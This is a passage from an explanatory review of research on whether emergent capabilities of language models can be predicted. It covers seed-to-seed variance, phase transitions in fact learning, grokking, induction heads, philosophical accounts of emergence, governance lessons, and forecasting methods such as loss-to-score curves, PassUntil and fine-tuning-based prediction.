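| 3 | 50% | 47.5% | 90% | 5% |
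| 4 | 70% | 64.5% | 90% | 5% |
| 5 | 90% | 81.5% | 90% | 90% |

Laboratory A would report that the ability emerges at size 3, and Laboratory B that it emerges at size 5, even though both used the same recipe and the average over many runs has no jump. With these chances, a laboratory that trains one model per size will see a single clean jump about 57% of the time. In nearly all other cases, its scores will go up and down.

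Zhao and colleagues rescored the addition runs with a measure that gives partial credit, the loss on the worst token in each answer. This measure has no threshold, but the runs still fell into two clusters because some networks had learned to add longer numbers and others hadn't.

A second experiment, on grammar, suggests why so few networks score in between. The team trained networks to turn statements into questions, using examples that fit two rules. The correct English rule moves the main auxiliary verb to the front, while the other moves whichever auxiliary comes first. Given "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", the correct rule produces "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" and the other produces "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" Most of the six-layer networks scored 100% on such sentences, but some scored zero, because a network that settles on one rule applies it to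 every sentence.

The chance of success doesn't always rise smoothly with size. In the addition experiment, it jumped when the networks went from two layers to three. In a counting task, widening the networks at first made success less likely. Some abilities also seem to require a minimum size. No one-layer network, however wide, could count over longer stretches than it had trained on. But that minimum can be well below the size at which most runs succeed, which is where a chart with one run per model would show the ability appearing.

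Nobody can afford to train a frontier model 200 times, so to study larger models Zhao and colleagues started with Qwen2.5, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba. They replaced the parameters in the last attention layer and the output layer with random values, then trained the model further on news articles mixed with MMLU questions. They repeated this with 80 random seeds. When MMLU questions made up 5% of the text, most copies of the half-billion-parameter model scored close to zero. At 10% the copies split into two groups, and above 20% they all scored around the level of guessing or better. Copies of the 1.5-billion-parameter model consistently reached that level at 10%. The loss on MMLU questions also split into two groups, but the loss on the training text varied smoothly across copies.

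This is a limited imitation of training a large model from scratch, since all the copies began with nearly the same parameters. Guessing would have earned 25%, so the low group's near-zero scores mean that those copies didn't answer in the multiple-choice format. The copies mainly gained or failed to gain a way of answering, and only to a small extent knowledge of the subjects.

If whole frontier models behave like this, even a perfect forecast of a capability could only give the probability that a model will have it. A developer who trains one large model would have to test the finished model to find out whether it does. Other models of the same size might also have a dangerous ability that this one lacks.

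### When facts become worth learning

Jumps can also have causes other than chance. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) produced jumps by making two kinds of text compete for a model's capacity. They invented 320,000 people, gave each a birth date, birth city, university, field of study and employer, and mixed the biographies into ordinary web text. They then trained models of 14 to 410 million parameters on the mixture.

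With the share of biographies fixed, the smaller models recalled almost none of the facts, but beyond a certain size, accuracy rose rapidly to over 60%. Changing the share while holding size fixed had a similar effect. On a larger set of 1.28 million people, a 410-million-parameter model recalled almost nothing when biographies made up 30% of the text, and 80% of the facts when they made up 40%. The jumps also appeared in the loss. More training did not remove them either. A 70-million-parameter model that had seen each biography about 3,000 times still recalled almost none of the facts when the share was 20%.

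Gu and colleagues explain this as a packing problem. A model has limited capacity, and training pushes it to store whatever lowers its average loss the most. Suppose that successive units of capacity used for web text lower the loss by 10, 8, 6, 4 and 3 points. Each unit used for biographies lowers it by 5, and two units are enough to store every biography. A model with three units does best by using them all for web text, so it learns no biographies. A model with five units, two thirds more capacity, does best by using the extra two for biographies, so it learns all of them.

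The same reasoning gives a formula for the threshold. Let M be the model's capacity, r the share of biographies in the training text, and p how often a given fact appears within the biographies. Suppose the loss on web text follows a scaling law

loss = C + A / M^α

where C, A and α are constants. The benefit of one more unit of capacity for web text is the slope of this curve, which shrinks in proportion to 1 / M^(α+1). The benefit of storing a biographical fact is proportional to r × p. When r is small, the two are equal at

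M_threshold ∝ (1 / (r × p))^(1/(α+1))

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", so the formula shows how the threshold moves, but someone has to measure the threshold at least once to fix the constant. Gu and colleagues estimated α at 0.283 from the loss on web text, which gives a predicted exponent of 1.283. A model with ten times the capacity should then learn facts about 19 times rarer. When they measured the thresholds directly, the exponent was 1.152, which means facts about 14 times rarer. The match is fairly close, given that the theory leaves out nearly everything about how training works.

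The theory also implies that deleting some facts from the training text can increase how many a model learns. If biographies keep the same share of the text but cover fewer people, each person appears more often, and that frequency may cross the threshold. When the team removed about 44% of the 1.28 million biographies, accuracy rose from near zero to about 40%, but it stayed near zero when they removed only 37.5%.

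Evidence from full-size models is less direct. Gu and colleagues tested three families of public models, Llama 2, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2, on questions about people and things with Wikipedia pages, and used page views as a stand-in for how often each fact appears in training text. Larger models could correctly answer questions about less popular facts. The relation between model size and popularity was roughly a straight line on logarithmic axes, as the formula implies, though its slope differed between families.

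Real training data contain facts that vary widely in rarity and difficulty, so Gu and colleagues expect the jumps to be harder to see there. A model could therefore suddenly learn one rare piece of knowledge, such as a step in making a weapon, while benchmark scores rose smoothly, and no one could predict this from small models' scores. But someone who knew how often that knowledge appeared in the training text, and who had measured thresholds for other facts, could estimate how large a model would need to be to learn it.

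### Grokking

Some abrupt changes happen within a single training run, without any change in the model's size or data. The best known is grokking, in which a network memorises its examples and then, much later, learns the rule behind them. Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, describe the original experiment, in which Power and colleagues (2022) trained small networks on modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap round as on a clock, so that 9 + 5 = 2. The networks soon got the training examples right but did no better than chance on new ones. After many more passes through the same examples, they suddenly got the new ones right as well.

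Accuracy is a thresholded measure, so it might jump suddenly even if the network changes gradually. Hong and Hong cite later work by Agarwal, Morcos and Krishnamurthy, who looked inside networks during the long stretch of flat test scores and found the parts of a general solution forming gradually. If they are right, a researcher who could read the network's internal state would have seen the change coming before the test scores rose. Other theorists treat grokking as a true phase transition, in which memorising and generalising are two competing stable states and the network switches from one to the other.

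It is uncertain how much of this applies to large language models. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that very long training might bring a similar shift from memorising to understanding. But grokking requires a network to see the same examples many times, and pretraining mostly doesn't repeat them. In Du and colleagues' experiments, 93% of the documents appeared only once. They suggest that a model could still master some patterns, such as addition, while far from mastering the text as a whole. According to *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, Abramov and colleagues (2025) produced grokking on a more realistic task, answering questions that require combining several real-world facts, after adding extra facts to the training data. Hong and Hong's own experiment adds little, because it follows a single model of 3.6 million parameters trained on Shakespeare.

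### Induction heads form on a timetable

Induction heads are the clearest case of an abrupt change in ordinary language models. An attention head is a component that lets a model draw on earlier tokens when it predicts the next one, and an induction head is an attention head that continues repeated patterns. If a letter has mentioned "Councillor Brandreth" once and the word "Councillor" comes up again, the head finds what followed it the first time and makes "Brandreth" more probable. This takes two heads in different layers. The first marks each token with the token that came before it, and the second uses those marks to find the place to copy from. The pair works for any name, including names that never occurred in training.

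Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, studied 34 models during training. In every model with more than one layer, induction heads formed within a short period early in training. During that period the models also gained most of their ability to use earlier text to predict later text, which the team measured by comparing the loss on the 500th token of a passage with the loss on the 50th. The change also appeared as a bump in the training loss. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) reports a similar change in small models trained on an artificial labelling task, where loss fell suddenly to near zero as the heads formed. Both studies observed the change in the loss, which has no pass mark.

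Olsson and colleagues showed cause and effect in small models. When they disabled the induction heads, the models got much worse at using earlier text, and when they changed the design so that the heads formed at a different time, the timing of the improvement shifted to match. For large models, their evidence was mainly correlational. Their broader suggestion, that these heads account for most of a large model's ability to learn from its prompt, is disputed. Yin and Steinhardt (2025) found that models rely on a different set of heads to learn a task from a few examples.

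Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, then asked whether anyone could calculate, before training began, when the heads would form. They first tracked the change with four measures, including accuracy and the average rank the model gave the correct token among the 50,257 possible tokens. All four changed abruptly, though accuracy changed slightly later than the others.

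They next varied two settings that a developer chooses in advance. The batch size B is the number of passages the model processes between one adjustment of its parameters and the next, and the context size C is the length of each passage in tokens. The number of training tokens at which induction heads form is roughly

N = 574,000 × B^0.63 × C^0.38

If each adjustment uses 512 passages of 1,024 tokens, the heads should form after about 400 million tokens, or about 780 adjustments. Model size made no significant difference across the range from 50 million to 7 billion parameters. The correlation between calculated and observed values was 0.986, and the timing hardly varied when Aoyama and colleagues repeated six set-ups with new random seeds.

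So a change can be abrupt under every measure and still happen at a predictable point. The thresholds that Gu and colleagues calculated are another, rougher example. In both cases, however, the researchers already knew what they were looking for and had seen it happen many times in models that took little compute to train. Aoyama's team fitted three constants to dozens of observed transitions. For an ability that no model has yet shown, a forecaster has no transitions to fit and may not know which setting or quantity controls the timing.

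## Does the theory of complex systems show that capabilities cannot be predicted?

The theory of complex systems doesn't show that AI capabilities are unpredictable. Some philosophers and legal scholars think a lack of data isn't the only reason new capabilities are hard to forecast. They argue that a large neural network is a complex system, like a brain or an economy, and that nobody can work out what such a system will do from knowledge of its parts. Physics and philosophy give that claim good support, but people successfully predict many things that they can't work out from the parts.

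### Knowing the parts is not enough

Much of this thinking goes back to *More Is Different*, an essay by the physicist Anderson (1972). He accepts that all ordinary matter obeys a few fundamental laws, but denies what he calls the "constructionist" hypothesis, that someone who knows those laws can work out from them how large things behave. His most striking example is superconductivity, in which a very cold metal carries electric current without resistance. Physicists took 30 years to explain it after they had all the fundamental laws they needed.

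However, large collections of atoms can settle into states that the laws of physics allow but that are hard to predict from them. An ammonia molecule is a small pyramid with a nitrogen atom at the tip and three hydrogen atoms at the base. It flips inside out about 30 billion times a second, so on average it points neither way, as expected from laws that favour neither direction. Phosphorus trifluoride has the same shape but heavier atoms, and nobody had seen it flip at a measurable rate. A sugar molecule from a living organism, with about 40 atoms, never reverses its twist. All three obey the same laws, but the larger molecules no longer show the laws' symmetry.

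Anderson's claim is about what people can derive from fundamental laws. He didn't claim that large things behave irregularly, or that people can't learn how they behave by observing them. He notes that scientists worked out the regular structure of crystals in the mid-19th century, partly from observation and without complicated reasoning. Physicists also knew the temperature at which mercury loses its electrical resistance decades before they could explain why.

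### Weak and strong emergence

The philosopher Bedau later made the idea more precise. In *Weak Emergence* (1997), he calls a state of a system weakly emergent if it can be derived from the rules governing the system's parts and from external conditions, such as the starting state, but only by simulating the system's history step by step.

Bedau's main example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each alive or dead. At every step, a dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a live cell dies if it has fewer than two or more than three live neighbours. One pattern of five live cells, the R pentomino, grows and sends out smaller patterns in all directions. It settles down after 1,103 steps, in an area of 51 by 109 cells. As far as anyone knows, the only way to find this out is to run it. Bedau admits he has no proof that a shortcut doesn't exist,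 but if there is none, even a calculator of unlimited speed would have to go through every step.

Chalmers (2002), in *Varieties of Emergence*, calls a fact about a whole strongly emergent if nobody could deduce it from facts about the parts, even in principle. He thinks consciousness is the only clear case. He lists neural networks among the systems whose high-level behaviour one can deduce from the low level, perhaps with great difficulty. That seems right for capabilities, because having a capability means producing certain outputs, and a computer calculates every output by arithmetic.

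AI capabilities are therefore at most weakly emergent. *A deductive argument for strong emergence based on the Halting Problem*, by Murialdo, Cespedes and Cifuentes, states that weak emergence "implies predictability but also incompressibility". This kind of predictability is of very little use to a developer, because the only exact simulation of a training run is another identical run, which costs as much and takes as long.

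But a forecaster rarely needs an exact derivation. In the Game of Life, a glider is a five-cell pattern that travels diagonally across the grid. Generally, the only way to tell whether a given random starting pattern will produce a glider within 100 steps is to run it. Bedau points out that one can run a large number of random patterns and count how many do. This gives a simple law that a random pattern produces a glider with probability k, which predicts quite well how many of the next thousand patterns will produce one.

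In *Strong Emergence Arising from Weak Emergence*, Schmickl (2022) similarly found that simple models of the whole grid predicted its large-scale properties, while a model built from the rules for single cells did not. The successful models needed data from earlier simulations, just as the formula for induction heads needed dozens of observed transitions.

### The argument from sensitivity

The fullest attempt to apply these ideas to language models comes from a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences. Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, argues roughly as follows:

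1. A neural network consists of simple units, called neurons, and people fully understand the arithmetic that each one does.
2. The network is nonlinear, which means that its outputs don't change in proportion to its inputs. If its layers were linear, they would collapse into a single layer, and the network couldn't learn anything complicated.
3. Such a network is extremely sensitive to its starting point. Changing a single initial weight (one of its parameters) by about 0.0000000001 can have as much effect as replacing all the weights with new random ones.
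4. So nobody can calculate the network's abilities from the behaviour of its neurons, or from its training data. People have to train the network and see.
5. Abilities that belong to the whole and can't be derived from the parts are emergent in the full sense, like those that physicists and biologists study, whether or not they appear suddenly.

Havlík concludes that predicting a model's abilities in advance is "very difficult and probably impossible".

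By Havlík's definition, an ability is emergent whatever the shape of its curve, so rescoring a test can't show that it isn't. But the definition also makes "emergent" less useful as a warning, because an emergent ability may be one that everyone expected. Havlík accepts this, and calls it a false impression that only unpredictable abilities are emergent. He also grants that extreme sensitivity doesn't by itself make a system unpredictable.

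The experiment behind the claim about sensitivity gives some reason for optimism about prediction. Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, trained a network to sort small photographs into ten categories. They then trained it again with the same random choices but changed one weight by the smallest amount the computer could represent, for example from −0.0066514308 to −0.0066514313. After one pass through the training photographs, the two networks' accuracy differed by 0.18 percentage points. The gap was 10.42 points after three passes, but only 0.12 points by the end of training, when one network was at 90.0% and the other at 90.12%.

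The two networks ended with very different weights but almost the same accuracy. Summers and Dinneen also trained 100 networks while varying every source of randomness at once. Accuracy typically differed from the average by about a quarter of a percentage point, although any two networks disagreed on about 11% of the photographs. Among small language models, perplexity stayed within a few tenths of 75.5, although pairs of models differed on about 17% of next-word predictions. Havlík is right that a tiny change can have as much effect as starting again with new random weights, but in these experiments starting again hardly changed how well the network performed overall.

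### Pressure and weather

A gas behaves in much the same way. A tiny difference in one molecule's path grows with every collision, and very soon nobody could say where any of the molecules will be. Yet the pressure of the gas follows a simple law,

P × V = N × k × T

where P is the pressure, V the volume, N the number of molecules, T the temperature and k a constant. If someone halves the volume and keeps the temperature the same, the pressure doubles, whatever path each molecule takes. Pressure is the combined effect of an enormous number of collisions, and their irregularities cancel out.

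Kaplan and colleagues compared their scaling laws to the ideal gas law. Havlík replies that physicists still dispute whether anyone can fully derive the laws of heat from the motion of molecules, since the derivation relies on some quantities that only large-scale experiments can supply. He may well be right about the derivation. But physicists, as he says, formulated the laws of pressure, temperature and volume before they looked for molecular causes, and those laws gave correct predictions all along.

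Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, showed how the cancelling works in neural networks. He trained 60,000 copies of a network on the same kind of photographs, changing only the random seed. About 36.2% of the copies classified one photograph correctly, and 60.7% classified another correctly. If the two results were independent, like separate coin tosses, 22.0% of the copies would get both right, and 21.8% did.

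When errors are independent, one can calculate how much test scores should vary from run to run. If n is the number of photographs and eᵢ is the share of copies that get photograph i wrong, the typical deviation from the average score is

√( e₁(1 − e₁) + e₂(1 − e₂) + … + eₙ(1 − eₙ) ) / n

For Jordan's 10,000 test photographs, this gives 0.145 percentage points, and he measured 0.149. That small variation was mostly luck. The quarter of copies that scored best on one half of the test beat the average on the other half by only 0.02 points.

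Weather is different because its disturbances don't reliably cancel out. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz found that rounding numbers in his weather model from about six decimal places to three changed the weather it produced. A small disturbance in the air can grow until it affects whether a storm crosses a region. Averaging rainfall across 500 towns doesn't make it much easier to predict if the same storm hits or misses all of them.

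Neural networks can behave like this too. Jordan found two exceptions to his result. One was unstable fine-tuning, in which copies of a language model called BERT-Large differed in real quality from one run to the next. The other was testing on data unlike the training data. The addition networks of Zhao and colleagues, which split into successes and failures, fit the second exception because they were tested on longer numbers than any in training. Results on ordinary tests are more uniform. In *Torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need* (2021), the final accuracies of 500 networks on familiar kinds of photographs form a single narrow peak.

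| What one wants to predict | What happens when only chance differs | Similar to |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy on photographs like those in training | Hardly changes | The pressure of a gas |
| Whether a network gets one difficult photograph right | Varies like a coin toss | The position of one molecule |
| Whether a network can add numbers longer than any in training | Nearly all right or nearly all wrong | Next month's weather |

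So a capability should be predictable, like pressure, if it combines many separate pieces of learning and the tasks are similar to the training data. General knowledge and the average score on a broad exam are likely examples. A capability is more likely to be unpredictable, like the weather, if it depends on one general method that the model may or may not learn, especially when the tasks are unfamiliar. Breaking into a computer network probably involves both, because an attacker needs thousands of separate facts about software and a way of carrying on when a plan fails. It is unknown how much a frontier model's hacking ability would vary from one training run to the next.

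This division is only a rough guide. Induction heads are a single mechanism, yet they form at nearly the same point in training regardless of the random seed. Weather-like outcomes can also have stable odds. For example, the addition networks' chance of success mostly rose gradually with size.

The comparison with a gas is limited because Jordan, and Summers and Dinneen, repeated one recipe many times, whereas a developer wants to know what a new recipe will produce. Stable results across seeds mean there is something regular to predict, but researchers still have to discover how those results depend on model size and data, as physicists discovered how a gas's pressure depends on its volume and temperature.

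A law can also fail outside the range in which people tested it. Someone who had only seen water between 20 and 60°C could chart its volume perfectly without knowing that it boils at 100°C. After seeing it boil once, they could predict the temperature at which it would boil again to within about a degree. Comparing new AI abilities to boiling or freezing therefore supports only the claim that an ability's first appearance is unpredictable, although writers usually make the comparison to stress how unpredictable the abilities themselves are.

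### Emergence as a simpler description

*Large Language Models and Emergence* takes almost the opposite view to Havlík's and argues that emergence makes prediction practical. It defends the older scientific sense of the word, in which emergence requires a simpler description of the whole that can predict what the system does. Describing a flowing liquid molecule by molecule would require the position and momentum of each one, but fluid dynamics needs only a few bulk quantities, such as mass and pressure. Engineers can build bridges without quantum mechanics for the same reason.

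Emergence in this sense does not require a sudden jump, because fluid dynamics is emergent without one. A sudden jump is also not sufficient, since a computer program may do nothing useful until the programmer adds the last loop and then work perfectly, even though there is still no simpler description of it. McKenzie (2025) reaches a compatible view in *Emergence*, which surveys the concept from physics to sociology. He defines an emergent property as one that the individual parts lack, and says nobody has established that unpredictability or discontinuity is either necessary or sufficient for it.

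*Large Language Models and Emergence* gives five conditions, at least some of which should hold before anyone calls a system emergent:

1. **Scaling:** adding more parts of the same kind produces a new organisation with a simpler description.
2. **Criticality:** the system changes rapidly or abruptly, as water does when it freezes, and its new organisation calls for a new description.
3. **Compression:** the system forms condensed internal representations and uses them to work better.
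4. **Novel bases:** the system finds a small set of building blocks, a sort of internal alphabet, for encoding regularities.
5. **Generalisation:** abilities that arise from one task also work on different tasks.

Emergence is harder to establish in language models than in crystals. A quartz crystal produces a voltage when squeezed. Nobody designed or trained its atoms to do this, and the effect comes from many simple parts that all follow the same rules. The paper calls such cases "knowledge-out". Brains, economies and language models are "knowledge-in" systems, which absorb structure from a complicated environment. Training adjusts each of a model's parameters separately, using text that already contains grammar, arithmetic and legal reasoning. A surprising ability may therefore come straight from the data, and researchers have to examine the model's internal workings to find out whether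 it has also reorganised itself, because a test score can't show this.

Few have done so convincingly. One team trained a model only on lists of legal moves in the board game Othello and found that it had formed an internal representation of the board, which looks like compression. But another study described the representation as a large "bag of heuristics", and there was only weak evidence that the model used it to choose moves. Induction heads look like a stronger case, because one short rule for copying repeated patterns predicts what they do. They form abruptly but on a predictable schedule, so emergence in this stricter sense can be both sudden and predictable.

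The strict definition may not matter to someone worried about safety. A model that breaks into a bank using a huge collection of memorised tricks does as much damage as one with an elegant internal theory of computer security. And even if a simpler description exists, people may not have found it. The paper acknowledges that there is no theory of which tasks models will master just by getting larger and which require a change in their internal structure. It gives good reasons not to infer unpredictability from emergence, but it doesn't offer a way to forecast capabilities.

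### Which lessons for governance depend on unpredictability?

Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, apply complexity theory to the markets, power grids and other systems around AI models, as well as to the models themselves. They hold that nobody can reliably predict capabilities or the harm that follows from them.

Their evidence about capabilities is mostly research on sudden jumps that other researchers dispute. They also cite FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. The mathematician Terence Tao predicted that the problems would resist AI for at least several years, but OpenAI's o3 soon solved over 25% of them, up from 2% for earlier models. This shows that an outstanding expert can misjudge the pace of progress, but it doesn't rule out a more accurate method of prediction.

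Much of Kolt and colleagues' advice would hold even if capabilities could be predicted. They urge regulators to act early and on a large scale because failures in connected systems can spread. A power cut can take down the internet, which can then cause more power cuts. They compare this to a pandemic, in which a lockdown works far better before the disease has spread. Suppose the harm from a faulty AI system doubles every week, while extra safeguards cost the same amount each week. A regulator who waits four weeks for a full study then faces 16 times the harm, but saves only four weeks' worth of safeguards. A regulator who knew exactly when the fault would begin to spread would have even more reason to act early. The argument depends on how closely the AI system is connected to others, and Kolt and colleagues accept that systems in closed environments probably pose less severe risks.

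They also want regulators to accept a lower standard of evidence. For example, a regulator might tighten safety standards if early red-teaming results suggest a problem. (In red-teaming, experts try to bring out a model's dangerous behaviour.) This advice depends partly on uncertainty, because a regulator with good forecasts would have less need to act on incomplete results. But even with fairly good forecasts, a regulator would have enough reason to act on them when testing is slow and harm spreads quickly.

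The advice to keep changing the rules as new information comes in depends most on capabilities being unpredictable. If regulators could foresee the next ten years of capabilities, they could write most of the rules now, with a date for each to take effect. Kolt and colleagues found that four prominent frameworks, including the EU's AI Act, all allow for revision but don't specify what information should prompt it. They think this vagueness has advantages, since rules that try to anticipate everything tend to fail. The vagueness also makes regulators depend heavily on measurement.

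## How well can a model's capabilities be predicted from smaller models?

Developers can forecast some of a large model's test scores from models trained with a thousandth of the compute. These forecasts work best on tasks that the smaller models sometimes complete. It is much harder to forecast an ability that no existing model shows, and a method designed for that purpose has worked only for models trained with up to about four times as much compute as the existing ones.

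### What OpenAI predicted about GPT-4

The best-known forecasts appear in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). Shortly after GPT-4's training began, the company predicted the model's final loss on a body of internal code. It fitted a curve to smaller models, none of which had used more than a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute:

L(C) = a × C^b + c

Here L is the loss, C is the training compute, and a, b and c are fitted constants. The constant b is negative, and c is the loss that remains however much compute a developer uses. OpenAI's prediction used no partial results from the run and was very close.

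The company also predicted a capability, namely how often GPT-4 would write correct programs for HumanEval, a set of short Python problems. This time the smaller models used at most a thousandth of the compute, and the curve was

average of −log(pass rate) = α × C^(−k)

where the pass rate is the share of attempts that work, and α and k are constants. The reasoning resembles that behind the formula for exact match, with a whole program in place of a ten-token answer. OpenAI registered the predictions before training ended, using only information available before it started.

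OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well the smaller models did on them. It published a chart for the third-easiest group, where the prediction was accurate. It reported that the other predictions were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest problems. The formula only works when pass rates are high enough to measure, so it can't predict results on problems that the smaller models never solve, and solving those would be most like gaining a new ability.

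OpenAI also named a task that remained hard to predict. In Hindsight Neglect, a model must judge whether a bet was a good decision given the odds, regardless of how it turned out. Larger models had been doing worse on it than smaller ones, but GPT-4 reversed the trend, so extrapolating from earlier models would have wrongly predicted a further decline.

OpenAI planned to register predictions for more capabilities before its future large training runs, and hoped others would do the same. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* notes that OpenAI didn't disclose its method. Researchers elsewhere therefore had to work out their own.

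### From compute to loss to score

The most common approach has two stages, with loss as the link between compute and test scores:

1. Train a series of small models with different amounts of compute.
2. Fit a curve that relates compute to loss, either on general text or on the correct answers to a benchmark.
3. Fit another curve that relates loss to the benchmark score. This one is often S-shaped, because scores start near the level of guessing and level off near the maximum.
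4. Use the compute curve to predict the large model's loss, and the score curve to turn that loss into a score.

Loss is a convenient link because models of different sizes often get similar scores when their losses are equal. Du and colleagues found this in their own models and in published charts for Meta's first LLaMA models, which had between 7 and 65 billion parameters.

Meta later used the two-stage method to predict the performance of its largest Llama 3 model, as *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes. The small models used between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 10²² operations. The forecast extended over four orders of magnitude of compute and only slightly underestimated the large model's performance. In *Scaling Laws for Predicting Downstream Performance in LLMs*, Chen and colleagues (2024) also accounted for changes in the mix of training data. They predicted the scores of models with 3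 and 7 billion parameters to within 10% on most benchmarks.

The weak point is the S-shaped curve, because a small error in the loss can become a large error in the score. Suppose that accuracy on some test follows

accuracy = 1 / (1 + e^(40 × (loss − 2.00)))

The slope of 40 sets how steep the curve is, and the midpoint of 2.00 is the loss at which accuracy reaches 50%. The table shows the effect of forecasting the loss 0.02 too high or too low.

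| Forecast loss | Accuracy if the true loss is 0.02 higher | Accuracy if the forecast is exact | Accuracy if the true loss is 0.02 lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.10 | 0.8% | 1.8% | 3.9% |
| 1.98 | 50% | 69% | 83% |
| 1.86 | 99.2% | 99.6% | 99.8% |

An error of 0.02 is only about 1% of the loss, but in the middle row it means the forecaster cannot tell whether a model will fail half the time or one time in six.

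The same forecast is much more accurate about when the ability will arrive. Under the scaling law of Kaplan and colleagues, lowering the loss from 1.98 to 1.96 takes about 22% more compute. A developer whose next model will use ten times the compute of the last can therefore be fairly sure that the ability will arrive with that model, even though nobody can predict the score of a model in the middle of the rise.

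This assumes that the forecaster knows the slope and midpoint. If every small model has a loss above 2.10, all of them score below 2%, and their results are little help in estimating the midpoint. To deal with this, Meta fitted the curve from loss to score using older models as well, which had been trained with more compute than its small ones. That is sensible, but it isn't possible for an ability that no model has yet shown.

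Forecasters can also leave out the loss and fit a single curve from compute to accuracy. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) compares the two approaches, using models trained with up to 6 × 10²¹ operations to predict larger ones. The single curve predicted better, even though the two-stage curves often fitted the smaller models more closely. This is probably because errors in the predicted loss grow when the forecaster converts it into a score. The largest models had 17 billion parameters and at most 350 billion tokens of training text, so these forecasts extended to at most about six times the compute of the largest models used to fit the curves. Meta's extended to thousands of times the compute, and the comparison doesn't show which method would do better over that range.

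### Counting very rare successes

Both approaches work poorly when small models score zero. In *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) suspected that the true success rate behind many of these zeros was small but positive. Their method, PassUntil, has a model answer the same question repeatedly until an answer passes. If the first success comes on attempt 20,000, the estimated success rate is 1 in 20,000, or 0.005%. They stopped if no answer had passed after about 100,000 attempts.

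They then assumed that the success rate depends on the number of parameters N as

success rate = e^(−c × N^(−α))

where c and α are constants. Taking logarithms twice gives

log(−log(success rate)) = log c − α × log N

which is a straight line when plotted against log N, and so is easy to extend. Hu and colleagues fitted it to models with between 0.03 and 1.5 billion parameters and used it to predict a model with 2.4 billion. They made one forecast from each test's average success rate. They made another by fitting a separate curve to each question, because some questions become easy at much smaller sizes than others. Where a question was too hard for the small models, they used the loss on its correct answer to help.

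| Test | Actual success rate | Forecast from the test average | Forecast from separate questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, models trained on code | 5.99% | 6.55% | 5.99% |
| HumanEval, models trained on code and other text | 4.28% | 5.19% | 4.40% |
| Working out dates | 0.346% | 0.377% | 0.352% |
| Guessing films from emoji | 0.261% | 0.238% | 0.311% |

The headline error of 0.05% comes from the best of these eight forecasts. The worst was off by 21%, which is still good for success rates that an ordinary test might record as zero. However, the forecasts extrapolated only a short way. The 2.4-billion-parameter model was 1.6 times as large as the largest model used to make them, and it used about 2.6 times the compute because Hu and colleagues increased the training text in proportion to size.

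PassUntil also needs a way to check thousands of answers automatically, and it doesn't suit multiple-choice tests, where lucky guesses hide any slight improvement.

A more worrying limitation appeared on eight tasks that require the model to continue an unusual pattern from examples in the prompt. On five of them, performance improved faster at larger model sizes, so a straight line fitted to the small models would underestimate the large ones. On the other three, the smallest models failed so often that the shape of the curve was unclear.

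Hu and colleagues suggest that a model may contain several methods for solving a problem, and that one that starts badly but improves quickly can overtake the others. The invented figures below assume that the model succeeds as often as whichever method works better.

| Relative size | Method A | Method B | What testers see | Forecast from the two smallest models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25% | 0% | 0.25% | |
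| 10 | 1.8% | 0.005% | 1.8% | |
| 100 | 7% | 8% | 8% | 7% |
| 1,000 | 17% | 54% | 54% | 17% |

The forecast for the third model is nearly right, so the forecaster would gain confidence just before the next forecast fails badly. There is little evidence that this happens in real models. A curve with two methods fitted the results better than a straight line, but it has twice as many adjustable constants, and Hu and colleagues describe their check as superficial.

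They also showed that the number of steps in a task doesn't explain the acceleration. When every step has to succeed, progress depends more and more on the step that improves most slowly. If each step follows the straight line, the rate of improvement for the whole task can't rise.

### Making an ability appear early

In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) tackled the harder problem of predicting when models that do no better than guessing will start to improve. They fine-tuned small models on examples of the task. This lets some models succeed at tasks they fail when given only a few examples in the prompt, and training on more examples lets even weaker models succeed.

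The loss at which the ability appears therefore depends on the number of fine-tuning examples. Snell and colleagues describe the relation as

E(D) = k × (log D)^α + C

where D is the number of examples, E is the loss below which models start to beat guessing, and k, α and C are constants. Suppose that the ability appears at a loss of 2.2 with 4,000 examples, 2.1 with 1,000 and 2.0 with 250. Each time the number of examples falls to a quarter, the required loss drops by 0.1. If that pattern continues, a model with only five examples in its prompt will need a loss of about 1.7. Nobody has to train such a model to make the forecast.

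Snell's team tested the method on OpenLLaMA, a family of open models. They used saved copies of the 3-billion-parameter version to predict the loss at which the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions would start to beat guessing on four tests. All four predictions were within 0.1 of the true loss. The team then removed the most capable of the small models to see how early the method would still work.

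| Test | Furthest successful forecast, as a multiple of training compute |
|---|---|
| MMLU | 4.3 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 3.9 |
| Judging whether sentences are grammatical (CoLA) | 2.3 |
| Common-sense questions (CommonsenseQA) | 1.9 |

A forecast counted as successful if it came within 0.1 of the true loss. Under Kaplan and colleagues' scaling law, lowering a loss of 1.9 by 0.1 takes about three times the compute, so the margin is generous compared with the distances in the table. Many of the forecasts were off by much less than 0.1. The method also correctly predicted that a second OpenLLaMA series, trained on different text, would start to beat guessing on MMLU at a higher loss than the first.

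Meta's Llama 2 models almost never solved the problems in APPS, a difficult programming benchmark. Even the 70-billion-parameter version solved only 0.16%. Snell and colleagues predicted that models trained on the same data would begin to succeed at about 325 billion parameters, with a likely range of 250 to 500 billion. They could not check this prediction because no larger Llama 2 model existed.

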